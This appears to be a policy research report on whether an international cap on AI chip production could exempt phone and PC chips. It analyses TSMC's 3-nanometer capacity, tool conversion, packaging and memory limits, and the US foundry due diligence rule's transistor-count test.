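In 2020, Apple's phone and Mac chips took over capacity that had made Huawei's phone chips. In 2026, AI processors are taking over EUV lines that TSMC first filled with phone and PC chips. This shift is ordinary business and breaks no rule, but a cap that exempted consumer chips would have to prevent it.

### How a phone process became an AI process

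TSMC began earning revenue from its 3-nanometer process, N3, in 2023. Its early customers were mainly phone and PC companies, according to the SemiAnalysis article *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Apple used N3 for its iPhone processors from the A17 to the A19 and for three generations of Mac chips. Qualcomm and MediaTek ordered phone processors, and Intel ordered processors for laptops and desktops.

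AI accelerators moved to N3 later. Google's TPU v7 was already in production in 2025. Amazon's Trainium3 and Nvidia's Rubin followed in 2026, though SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more of its older Blackwell chips than Rubins that year. Some other data center chips also use N3, including Nvidia's Vera CPU and the switches that connect its GPUs.

The processes in TSMC's N3 family use different amounts of scanner time. The first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much for what it offered. Its successor, N3E, needs far fewer EUV layers, so a fab that moved a scanner from an N3B product to an N3E product, such as the TPU v7, would get more wafers from the same scanner hours.

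Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis's own model and include CPUs and networking chips for AI data centers as well as accelerators. The article appeared in March, so even the 2026 figure was mostly a forecast.

In the same model, phone makers start 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. If phones used all the N3 wafers that AI didn't, total N3 production would be about 1.1 million wafers, with about 650,000 for AI. PC chips also use some, so the real totals would be larger. Moving every phone wafer to AI would then raise AI's use of N3 by up to two-thirds. That is about twice the 31% estimated from TSMC's company-wide revenue shares, because N3 has more phone wafers relative to AI wafers. If AI's share reaches 86% in 2027, moving everything else on N3 to AI would raise AI's use by at most 16%. The consumer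 production on N3 that an exemption would protect is shrinking fast, though much of it is moving to the next process, N2.

Wei told analysts in July that TSMC has a very good idea of its customers' product plans several years ahead, so it had time to prepare for these chips. The move from phones to AI therefore doesn't show how quickly a fab could make an unexpected switch.

### What TSMC's accounts can confirm

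TSMC doesn't publish N3 output by product, and its definition of AI is narrower than SemiAnalysis's. On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company can't tell CPUs for AI servers from CPUs for conventional ones, so it leaves both out of its AI revenue. If TSMC can't sort server CPUs by use, it can't certify which ones qualify for an exemption, though phone processors should be easier to identify.

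The accounts allow a rough check on the direction of the change. The table uses TSMC's April and July calls and 张's transcript of the October call.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC revenue | N3 share of wafer revenue | N2 share of wafer revenue | Phone revenue, change from previous quarter | High-performance computing revenue, change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | $35.9 billion | 25% | Not listed | −11% | +20% |
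| Q2 | $40.2 billion | 30% | 3% | −4% | +20% |
| Q3 | $46.7 billion | 33% | 8% | +10% | +22% |

If wafer revenue grew in line with total revenue, N3 revenue rose by about 70% between the first and third quarters. Phone revenue from all processes rose by only about 5%, or half a billion dollars. Phones could explain N3's growth only if phone makers had been moving to N3 from older processes, but their newest designs were going to N2. So most of the growth must have come from high-performance computing, which fits SemiAnalysis's account but doesn't confirm the 60% figure.

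TSMC was also increasing N3 output during this time by converting 5-nanometer machines to N3 and getting more wafers from its existing lines, so some of the additional wafers for AI chips were not taken from phone chips. Higher prices may account for part of the revenue growth.

How many N3 wafers phone makers gave up depends largely on who was buying N2, which brought in roughly $3.7 billion in the third quarter. If all of that came from phones, phone revenue from TSMC's older processes fell by about a third between the first and third quarters; if none of it did, that revenue rose slightly. The actual change was probably somewhere in between, because N2 serves both phones and AI.

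Later reporting supports the forecast that AI's share will keep growing. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, wrote in September that 3-nanometer capacity was still short and that Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna, was getting more of it after taping out more AI chips. TSMC usually stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it is now adding 3-nanometer fabs, including one in Tainan that should start production in the first half of 2027 and one in Arizona that should start in the third quarter of that year. In October it announced another fab in Tainan for 2028.

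These fabs won't help much in 2027. Wei said in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach volume production, so much of the growth in AI wafers that year will have to come from existing lines. Even so, an 86% share of N3 wouldn't mean that TSMC had abandoned phones. Chen's supply chain sources said Apple and Nvidia dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging.

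### How many AI processors a phone wafer becomes

Chiam and colleagues calculate how many AI processors AI companies could make if phone makers gave up 5% or 25% of their N3 wafers. Dividing their results by the number of wafers gives the number of processors per wafer.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Rubin GPUs | Rubins per wafer | TPU v7s | TPU v7s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
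| 5% | 21,850 | About 0.1 million | 4.6 | About 0.3 million | 13.7 |
| 25% | 109,250 | About 0.7 million | 6.4 | About 1.5 million | 13.7 |

The two Rubin rates probably differ because of rounding. At 6.4 Rubins per wafer, the smaller transfer would yield 140,000 Rubins, which rounds to 0.1 million. The 25% case gives the better estimate, about 6 Rubins or 14 TPU v7s per wafer. At those rates, one lot of 25 wafers moved from phones would yield about 160 Rubins or 340 TPU v7s.

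A simple count of dies gives a higher number of Rubin processors per wafer. About 60 of the largest AI dies fit on a wafer, and in SemiAnalysis's earlier example, 30 of them were free of defects. If each processor needs two such dies, one wafer would be enough for 15 processors, which is close to the implied rate for the TPU but more than twice the rate for Rubin.

The other N3 chips in a Rubin system could explain part of the gap, if SemiAnalysis's model reserves wafers for them. The model would have to reserve more wafer area for CPUs, switches and other supporting chips than for the GPU dies, which seems like a lot. Lower yield could also contribute, but it would explain the whole gap only if about 13 of the 60 dies on each wafer were usable, and Nvidia can normally sell some dies with small defects. Both factors could plausibly play a part, but neither is confirmed.

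If the supporting chips explain most of the gap, a country that already had enough CPUs and switches could use diverted wafers for GPU dies alone and get closer to 15 Rubins per wafer. An inspector enforcing a cap who assumed 6 Rubins per wafer would then underestimate what a diverted lot could produce.

### Why phone makers are using less of N3

According to Chiam and colleagues, phone companies had placed their 2026 orders expecting unit sales to grow slightly. By March there were signs that sales would instead fall by a little over 10%, because more expensive memory was pushing up phone prices. When phone companies respond by cutting wafer orders, TSMC can offer the capacity to AI customers.

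This probably had less effect on N3 than on the phone market as a whole. TSMC uses N3 to make processors for expensive phones, and Wei said in April that high-end phones were doing better than the rest of the market. TSMC's phone revenue rose 10% in the third quarter, although Apple's autumn launches usually bring extra orders then.

AI is also partly responsible for the memory prices, because the HBM in accelerators uses production capacity that could make ordinary memory. A cap on AI chips would ease that shortage, and phone makers might then want more wafers. Diverting phone capacity to AI chips would then be a little harder to hide, since a phone company with firm orders would notice if its chips didn't arrive. When phone demand is weak, a fab has idle exempt capacity and fewer customers waiting for it.

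Phone makers are also moving to N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process. They had already planned some of this move, but the shortage on N3 has sped it up. Liu (2026), in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs*, reported in July that phone-chip companies were moving their flagship processors to N2 mainly to avoid the heavily booked N3 lines and secure more supply. This shift frees N3 capacity without reducing the number of phone chips.

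AI chips are following phone chips to N2, TSMC's 2-nanometer process. AMD's MI400 accelerator uses N2 for its main compute dies and N3 for other parts. TSMC's first revenue from N3 phone chips came about two years before production of Google's TPU v7 on N3. An agreement that exempted a whole process because it mostly made phone chips could therefore be out of date within a few years. To avoid this, the agreement would need to exempt particular products instead, or let inspectors regularly review the list of exempt processes.

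TSMC's preferences may have sped up the change. Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" and write that it is clearly giving AI customers priority over consumer electronics. TSMC earns more from AI chips because they have larger dies and more complex packaging. AI chips have also driven most of TSMC's recent growth, and their buyers can show computing commitments that run for several years.

Wei told analysts in April that TSMC does not "pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." He had good reason to reassure phone companies, which TSMC will need if AI demand falls. But SemiAnalysis's case is mostly about TSMC's motives. It would be stronger if it showed that TSMC had turned down a phone company's firm order in favor of an AI customer.

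The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. If TSMC gave wafers to the customers who made the largest and longest commitments, AI companies would benefit even though the same rule applied to everyone. TSMC does help decide how scarce wafers are divided. Wei said in July that TSMC was working with customers to balance supply among CPUs, GPUs and other AI processors, and Chen reported in September that TSMC had adjusted its allocation of advanced capacity after major customers changed their orders. It remains unclear whether TSMC would put an AI order ahead of an equally firm phone order.

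### Advanced packaging as a limit

A finished AI wafer still needs advanced packaging, which a production line for phone chips doesn't provide. TSMC's main method, CoWoS, places the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer that carries the wiring between them. The assembly then goes onto a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the computer.

In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the packaging limit was easing and that N3 wafers had become the main bottleneck. But TSMC's Wei called packaging capacity "very tight" in April, and in July he said it was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. He welcomed competition from Intel's packaging technology because it would help customers use more TSMC wafers. The machines that test finished chips were also in short supply.

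The evidence on TSMC's packaging was more encouraging. He Jun, its vice president for advanced packaging, said that TSMC had doubled CoWoS capacity three years in a row and that supply was now "very close" to demand, according to Wallstreetcn's *TSMC's "Mr. CoWoS"* (August 2026). He expected the worst shortage in the coming years to be in memory, followed by substrates.

The views of He and Wei are compatible if a small shortage was still enough to hold back some customers, or if Wei also had substrates and testing in mind. In September, Chen described CoWoS as still in short supply. In late October, 三立新聞網's *台積電CoWoS將漲價2成？* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, described longer packaging lead times and a rumored TSMC price increase of up to 20%. Together, these reports make it likely that packaging is still tight at the end of 2026.

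Packaging would limit a sudden switch even if supply and demand were in balance. Chiam and colleagues explain that TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around the number of N3 wafers it expects to have, since extra packaging lines would be useless without wafers. Moving 109,250 phone wafers to AI would increase AI's N3 wafers in 2026 by as much as a sixth, and packaging lines sized for the original plan would have little capacity for the extra wafers.

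Companies other than TSMC could package some of those wafers. Nvidia used the packaging company Amkor for H200 accelerators intended for China, and ASE, another packaging company, has also done CoWoS work. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are adopting Intel's packaging method to differing degrees. A country planning to leave an agreement could also store finished wafers and package them over the following months. Packaging slows the conversion of phone capacity into AI hardware, but such a country could avoid part of the delay. An agreement that monitored only TSMC's packaging lines would miss these workarounds.

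### High-bandwidth memory as a limit

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM for accelerators. They make it from DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, but HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. Chiam and colleagues expect that ratio to approach four with HBM4, the generation memory companies are introducing in 2026. Each accelerator also needs more HBM than before; Rubin has 50% more than Blackwell.

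A fall in consumer demand would free some memory production as well as processor wafers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% drop in consumer device shipments would free memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand, measured in bits. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the freed wafers could meet only about 20–27% of that demand. Memory makers would also need enough equipment to stack and test the HBM.

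SemiAnalysis's main forecast was that consumer shipments would fall 10–15%. For a 10% fall, the same calculation gives only 8–11% of the year's HBM. Even that isn't really spare, because Chiam and colleagues believe memory makers had already planned for a decline of this size, and growing demand from servers would absorb much of the freed memory.

Memory companies also had less reason to switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM, because rising DRAM prices had closed or even reversed HBM's once large margin advantage by March. An AI company that unexpectedly obtained more N3 wafers would probably have to pay more than the current contract price for the HBM to go with them. Some suppliers were also having trouble making HBM4 fast enough for Nvidia at acceptable yields.

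These limits are strong in 2026 because AI production is using almost all the packaging and HBM it can get. They could become much weaker under a strict cap. If an agreement halved AI chip production but left the packaging and HBM plants in place, about half of their AI capacity would be idle, and a fab could use it to turn diverted phone wafers into finished AI chips. An exemption for phone chips would be safer if the agreement also limited CoWoS-type packaging and HBM, which would have little effect on phone buyers because phones use neither.

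## Converting 5-nanometer tools to 3-nanometer production

When TSMC moved N3 wafers from phone chips to AI chips, it only had to change masks and recipes on lines that already ran N3. TSMC has also been expanding N3 by taking machines from its 5-nanometer lines. Converting these machines takes longer because engineers have to set up and requalify each one for a different process. These conversions matter for an exemption because a scanner that prints phone chips on an exempt process could later print AI chips on another.

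### Why TSMC turned to conversion

In October 2025, an analyst on TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) asked whether the company would add N3 capacity the following year. Wei answered that TSMC was optimizing its existing N5 and N3 capacity and that new buildings would go to N2. With no new N3 buildings planned, conversion and higher productivity were the main ways to get more N3 wafers.

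Wei was more explicit in January, saying on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company would "convert N5 capacity to support the N3 wherever necessary." On the same call, chief financial officer Wendell Huang described flexible use of N7, N5 and N3 capacity as a way to support profits.

By April the plan had changed to include the three new N3 fabs, but none would open in time to relieve the shortage in 2026. TSMC was still converting 5-nanometer tools in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, where it has a large cluster of fabs, and Wei said in July and October that the work was continuing.

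On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for 3-nanometer and newer processes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big." TSMC also said in July that it was paying inflated prices for tools, and by October, according to 张's transcript, it was describing equipment supply as tight. A scanner already in Tainan is therefore much more useful than one on order.

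Converting N5 tools, though, means that TSMC gives up wafers that are probably very profitable. Huang said on an April call that margins on a process are generally very high once its equipment has fully depreciated. An analyst on the call noted that N3 began production in late 2022 and expected some of its equipment to be fully depreciated by 2027. If N5's equipment follows the same schedule, the machines that started production in 2020 were fully depreciated in 2025. A company would give up such wafers only for something it valued more, but a government breaking out of an agreement would hardly care about the lost profit.

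### What engineers have to change

N5 and N3 use the same basic kind of transistor, the FinFET, in which current flows through a thin upright fin of silicon. SemiWiki, a chip industry site, describes N3 as the last of TSMC's FinFET processes. N2 replaces the fin with stacked horizontal sheets, so converting an N5 line to N2 would change more of the steps that form the transistor than converting it to N3 would.

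EUV scanners are among the easiest machines to reuse because all ordinary ones have the same wavelength and aperture and take masks of the same size. The main difficulty is lining up each layer precisely with the one below it. N3 leaves less room for error, so an older scanner may need an upgrade. The fab could also assign it to the less demanding layers.

Most other types of machine also carry over, including DUV scanners, furnaces, cleaning equipment and the tools that measure wafers. Etching and deposition machines need more work, because N3 has different films and finer shapes. Some will need new chambers or gas supplies, while others may only need new recipes.

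The line also needs a different mix of machines. N3E, the version of N3 that most new designs use, needs more EUV exposures per wafer than N5. Every extra exposure adds coating, developing, etching and cleaning steps. If TSMC converted a complete N5 line without adding machines, the line would finish fewer wafers a month, and some groups of machines would be overloaded while others stood partly idle.

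Engineers then have to qualify each machine for N3, even if it has processed N5 wafers without trouble for years. Next, they send trial wafers through the whole line. At SemiAnalysis's figure of 10 weeks per pass, two rounds of trials would take 20 weeks. TSMC can shorten this work by copying settings from nearby N3 lines that already run well, but a company converting its first line couldn't.

TSMC may not always convert whole lines. In April, Wei spoke of converting tools "to support 3-nanometer capacity" and separately listed flexible capacity support among N7, N5 and N3. Focus Taiwan, a news service, described the tool conversion as converting 5-nanometer capacity in Taiwan's fabs to 3-nanometer. The flexible support could mean something less permanent, such as sending N3 wafers to another line for a few steps and bringing them back. TSMC didn't explain the difference in its prepared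 remarks.

If N3 wafers do travel between lines, the original N7 lines, which have no EUV, could help only with other steps, such as printing coarser layers or depositing metal. They would add no EUV time of their own, so a cap on EUV hours would still hold. But they could clear a bottleneck elsewhere on the N3 line and let its EUV scanners run for more hours, so a regulator couldn't safely rule out that a fab without EUV machines had helped make AI chips.

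### How long a conversion takes

The estimate that conversion takes 6 to 12 months comes from a technology blog. TSMC did not say how long it takes in its prepared remarks on its five calls from October 2025 to October 2026. The blog reported in 2026 that TSMC was converting 4-nanometer lines left idle by weak phone demand, and that phone-chip companies had cut their orders by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, or 15 to 20 million chips. The 4-nanometer process, N4, is an improved version of N5, and TSMC counts the two in the same family.

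The two order figures are consistent with each other. They imply roughly 700 chips per wafer, which is about right for phone processors a little smaller than 100 square millimeters. But a one-time cut of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers seems too small to free a production line. TSMC's N5 capacity for 2021 was already forecast at more than 120,000 wafers a month, so the cut equals only five to eight days of production. The same cut every month would free up to a quarter of that capacity, which is plenty to convert.

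Six to 12 months is plausible for converting a line that needs some physical work. In a six-month conversion, two rounds of trial wafers would leave only about six weeks for moving, changing and qualifying machines. TSMC might manage that with a few tools, or with a line close to its existing N3 production. A year-long conversion would leave about 32 weeks for the same work. If production wafers then take another 10 weeks to finish, the first would come out roughly 8 to 14 months after the conversion began.

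This is still much faster than building a fab, which takes two to three years. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a report on the April call, forecast that supply would stay tight for the next three years even with the conversions.

### What a block of N5 scanner time is worth on N3

Converted scanners print fewer N3 wafers than N5 wafers in the same time. The number of N3 wafers depends on how many EUV exposures each process needs:

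W₃ = W₅ × (E₅ / E₃) × (R₃ / R₅)

W₅ is the number of N5 wafers the fab gives up, and W₃ is the number of N3E wafers it can print instead. E is the number of EUV exposures per wafer on each process, where an exposure is one pass of the whole wafer through the scanner. R is the number of exposed wafers per hour. TSMC doesn't publish its exposure counts, but the commonly reported figures are about 14 for N5 and 19 for N3E.

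If the scanners run at the same speed on both processes, the 14,000 exposures used for 1,000 N5 wafers are enough for about 740 N3E wafers. Using SemiAnalysis's count of about a dozen EUV masks for a 5-nanometer design would lower the result to about 630. If the N3E layers needed a higher dose of light and each pass took 10% longer, the result would fall from 740 to 670.

Newer machines have the opposite effect because they expose more wafers per hour. An NXE:3600D rated at 160 wafers an hour needs 87.5 hours for those 14,000 exposures, and an NXE:3800E rated at 220 needs 64. A fab that used an 87.5-hour allowance on the newer machine could print about 1,010 N3E wafers, slightly more than the number of N5 wafers it gave up. A cap that counted exposures instead of hours would avoid this problem.

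At the rates SemiAnalysis's figures imply, 740 N3 wafers would be enough for about 10,000 of Google's TPU v7 processors or 4,500 Nvidia Rubins. But a chipmaker converting phone capacity to AI chips might do better to keep the line on the 5-nanometer family, where Nvidia's Blackwell is already in production. Each Blackwell processor has two large dies, so at 30 flawless dies per wafer, 1,000 wafers would yield about 15,000 processors. The processor counts aren't directly comparable, because Rubin is more powerful and its figure may include wafers for supporting chips.

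A fairer test compares the computing power each wafer yields. An N5 wafer takes 14 exposures and an N3E wafer takes 19, so the N3E wafer has to deliver at least 1.36 times as much AI performance for conversion to be worthwhile in scanner time. Conversion might meet that test over a long period, but the months lost to it would be a major drawback for a country trying to produce as many AI chips as possible within a year.

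### How much of N3's growth came from conversion

TSMC doesn't say how many wafers conversion has added, or give N3's capacity growth for 2026 separately. On the July call, an analyst cited a chart from a TSMC event that showed combined N3 and N5 capacity growing 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, which would triple it. Wei said the figure was now bigger. A combined figure can't show how much capacity TSMC has converted, and each conversion lowers it slightly because 1,000 N5 wafers become only about 740 N3 wafers.

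Revenue gives a rough idea. The table uses the process shares from TSMC's calls and assumes that wafer revenue grew at the same rate as total revenue. The last two columns set the third quarter of 2025 at 100.

| Quarter | N3 share of wafer revenue | N5 share of wafer revenue | N3 revenue, indexed | N5 revenue, indexed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 37% | 100 | 100 |
| Q4 2025 | 28% | 35% | 124 | 96 |
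| Q1 2026 | 25% | 36% | 118 | 106 |
| Q2 2026 | 30% | 33% | 158 | 108 |
| Q3 2026 | 33% | 28% | 202 | 107 |

N3 revenue doubled in a year, while N5 revenue rose by about 7%. If TSMC had converted much of a busy N5 operation, N5 revenue should have fallen unless prices rose sharply. A 10% price increase, for example, would imply that N5 wafer output fell by only about 3%. TSMC could have converted more capacity than that if the machines had been idle, as the blog reported, or if higher productivity and support from the N7 lines made up for the lost tools.

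Even a sizable conversion would explain only a small part of N3's growth. If TSMC converted a tenth of an N5 capacity of 120,000 wafers a month, and got 740 N3 wafers for every 1,000 N5 wafers, it would add about 106,000 N3 wafers a year. That is roughly a tenth of the 1.1 million that SemiAnalysis's figures imply for 2026. The rest of the doubling would have to come from higher prices, better productivity and machines TSMC had originally bought for N3.

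### Exempting a process or a production line

An agreement could exempt consumer chips by listing processes the cap doesn't cover. N5 would be a poor choice, because AI chips are already made on it and a fab could increase their output without converting anything. A process with no AI designs would be safer at first. But a company might bring an AI design to that process faster than it could convert the machines, since the first volume wafers can come out about 20 weeks after tape-out, plus time for masks and tests.

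Listing production lines instead would tie the exemption to particular machines, but TSMC's plans changed too quickly for such a list to stay accurate. Between October 2025 and October 2026, TSMC went from planning no new N3 fabs to planning four, and it kept moving tools out of its 5-nanometer lines. An inspector who reviewed the list once a year could have spent much of that time checking lines whose scanners had already been moved.

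The agreement could deal with this by tracking each EUV scanner by serial number and requiring notice before a fab moved it or qualified it for another process. A conversion would be easier to spot than a change of masks because it takes months, involves deliveries of new parts, and requires trial wafers before volume production. ASML would probably know about scanner upgrades too, because its engineers service the machines.

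Notice alone wouldn't be enough if the new process also made consumer chips. A fab could openly convert an exempt N5 phone line into an exempt N3 phone line, and TSMC's customers might want this for ordinary reasons. The conversion would take 6 to 12 months without breaching the agreement. After that, a government that already had masks for an N3 accelerator could break out by changing masks. Other countries would have about 10 weeks before the first AI wafers came out, instead of the 8 to 14 months they might have expected.

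## The US foundry rule of 2025: exempting chips by transistor count

An agreement that exempts consumer products, rather than whole processes or production lines, needs a test to distinguish phone chips from AI chips. The closest thing in existing law is a US export rule of January 2025, usually called the foundry due diligence rule. It requires fabs to treat nearly every advanced processor as a restricted AI chip until someone the US government trusts vouches that it isn't one. One way to vouch for a chip is to count its transistors, the tiny switches that make up its circuits. The rule covers only shipments, but a production cap could use the same test.

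### How the presumption works

*Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department. It applies to fabs and to the companies that package and test chips from finished wafers. The rule covers logic chips, which process data instead of storing it, made on a 16/14-nanometer or newer process or with non-planar transistors such as FinFETs. That includes every phone processor and AI accelerator that TSMC makes with EUV. Before shipping one of these chips, the company must presume that it is a restricted AI chip for data centers.

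Performance decides whether a chip really is restricted. The measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed at multiplying two numbers and adding a third, in trillions of these operations per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each one as two operations, and the bit length is the size of the numbers. A chip with an advertised speed of 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, which is high enough for it to be restricted. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 is also restricted if it has at least 5.92 points of TPP per square millimeter. The definition already has an exemption for consumer chips, which covers any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centers.

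A fab has trouble checking any of this. Its contract may forbid it to analyze the customer's design file, and the Bureau of Industry and Security notes that performance is hard to work out even from the file. Some customers also lie, as TSMC found when processor dies it had made for another company turned up in Huawei's AI chips. The bureau therefore looked for properties that companies other than the customer could verify. A fab always knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the main change as an end to relying solely on the customer's word.

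The bureau had used transistor counts before. In earlier guidance, it told fabs to be suspicious of a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. The bureau then concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limit, so fabs had no guidance on the orders a dishonest customer would place.

### Who can vouch for a chip

If the chip's designer is on a list of approved companies, its datasheet is enough. The original list has 33 names, including Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek, which design phone processors, and Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon, which design AI accelerators. A second group, "authorized" designers, can also vouch for their own chips. These companies must be headquartered in Taiwan or a listed partner country, and must not have a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They must also give the fab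 information about themselves and their chips, which the fab reports to the US government every quarter.

For everyone else, the transistor count matters. The fab can vouch for it if it packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries. Otherwise one of 24 approved packaging companies can do so, among them Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. The count must be below these limits:

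| Year the chip ships | Chip packaged with HBM | Chip without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | No separate figure |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The gap in 2028 is probably a drafting mistake. Read literally, the rule lowers the limit for chips without HBM back to 30 billion transistors for a year. Another paragraph reverses the test by requiring fabs to presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted, while the bureau's explanation refers to chips above them. If an international agreement contained similar mistakes, a country that wanted to cheat could dispute what the agreement required.

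The exemptions let most trade through. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the rule to add only about 375 license applications a year, because the designers it trusts account for most of advanced fabs' sales.

### The rule at the end of 2026

The foundry rule is in force, but for more than a year it wasn't clear that fabs had to follow it. The license requirement behind the presumption first appeared in the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the government announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), warned in an August 2026 letter that fabs might conclude they could again ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China. As far as his committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had published a letter describing the problem as a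 loophole that was still open.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and kept the presumption for fabs and packaging companies. It also added license requirements for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Designers in places that face a license requirement now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The rule's summary mentions no change to the transistor limits.

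The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. The Korean trade press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes it as a sharp cut to the fast track through approved packaging companies, meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering chips through shell companies in other countries. So for some designers, a transistor count from a trusted packager may no longer be enough, a sign that the government has little confidence in the count alone.

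The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline for authorized designer status from April 13 to December 31, 2026. After that date, a designer can be authorized only if it has applied for the approved list, and the authorization can last only 180 days.

### Real chips against the limit

The table applies the 30-billion limit to consumer and AI chips. The transistor counts come from the chips' designers and are rounded to the nearest billion. The TPP values for Nvidia's and Groq's chips follow from their published speeds, and those for Apple's chips are rough upper estimates.

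| Chip | Used in | Transistors | HBM | TPP | Below 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple A17 Pro | Phones | 19 billion | No | Under 1,000 | Yes |
| Apple M4 | Laptops and tablets | 28 billion | No | Under 1,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 | Gaming PCs | 31 billion | No | About 2,000 | No |
| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 | Gaming PCs | 46 billion | No | About 3,600 | No |
| Apple M3 Max | High-end laptops | 92 billion | No | Under 1,600 | No |
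| Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090 | Gaming PCs | 92 billion | No | About 6,700 | No |
| Groq's first accelerator | Data centers | 27 billion | No | About 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia L4 | Data centers | 36 billion | No | About 1,900 | No |
| Nvidia H100 | Data centers | 80 billion | Yes | About 15,800 | No |
| Nvidia B200 | Data centers | 208 billion | Yes | About 36,000 | No |

The phone processor passes easily. The A17 Pro dates from 2023, but a successor could have 50% more transistors and still be under the limit. Ordinary laptop chips pass by a small margin. Large laptop processors and most of the gaming chips fail, although the RTX 5070 would pass in 2027, fail in 2028 if the gap in the limits is taken literally, and pass again in 2029.

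No other transistor limit would sort these chips correctly. Apple's M3 Max has more transistors than Nvidia's H100 but less than a tenth of its TPP, because Apple uses them for general-purpose processors, graphics and memory circuits. Groq's accelerator has fewer transistors than Apple's M4 but a TPP well above the 4,800 limit. Sorting by TPP works much better. Apple's chips fall far below all the restricted accelerators except the small L4, and the only consumer chip above 4,800 is the RTX 5090, which can run AI models at high speed.

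The rule works in practice because the transistor count is a fallback that mostly affects small or new designers the government hasn't vetted. Apple can ship the M3 Max based on its own datasheet, and Nvidia can do the same with the RTX 5080. The RTX 5090 remains restricted even with an accurate datasheet, though license exceptions cover some sales of powerful chips that aren't meant for data centers.

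An agreement between rival governments couldn't rely on trusted designers as the US rule does. The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps companies with a Chinese parent off its lists because they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to fabs. Under an international cap, a government that wanted to cheat could put the same pressure on its own companies, wherever they were. Inspectors would have to rely more on the transistor count, the weaker part of the US system, or test the chips' performance themselves.

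### How to count without counting

Nobody counts transistors one at a time. The rule provides a shortcut:

Approximate count = transistor density × die area

Transistor density is the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. A package can hold several dies, so the fab or packaging company multiplies density by area for each advanced logic die and adds up the results. At 200 million transistors per square millimeter, roughly the density of the 3-nanometer generation, a 100-square-millimeter phone processor has an approximate count of 20 billion, and a die reaches the 30-billion limit at 150 square millimeters.

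The shortcut lets inspectors measure a die without seeing the design. It usually overestimates the transistor count, since real designs don't fill the whole die at maximum density. The error hardly matters for a small die on an older process, but it becomes a problem as processes improve. Published estimates for N2's densest circuits are around 300 million transistors per square millimeter. At that density, the same 100-square-millimeter phone processor is counted as having 30 billion transistors and doesn't qualify for the exemption.

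For borderline cases, the fab or packaging company can use design software to estimate the transistor count from the layout file. This is more accurate, but some contracts don't allow a fab to analyze that file. A treaty that used the shortcut would have to raise its limits with each new process or give inspectors access to the layouts of phone chips. Companies such as Apple would resist giving that access.

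### Why packaging is the point of inspection

A fab can accurately count the transistors on each die and still be wrong about the finished product, because printing a die on a scanner doesn't reveal how many dies will go into one product. For example, a customer could order dies with 25 billion transistors each and have the fab ship them to a packaging company, which joins four of them into an accelerator with 100 billion transistors.

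The Bureau of Industry and Security anticipated this case, describing a customer that orders a die just below the old 50-billion-transistor limit and then hires a packaging company to build something much more powerful from it. The rule covers such a product because it counts transistors at the last step, when all the dies are in the package. It also assigns the count to companies that could lose business if they misreport it. An applicant for either approved list must keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

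However, this check comes late for a cap on scanner time, because the fab has already used the scanner hours when a packaging company sees the dies. With a cycle time of ten weeks, the fab started the wafers at least ten weeks earlier. A country could also store unpackaged wafers until it left the agreement, and the packaging company would never see them.

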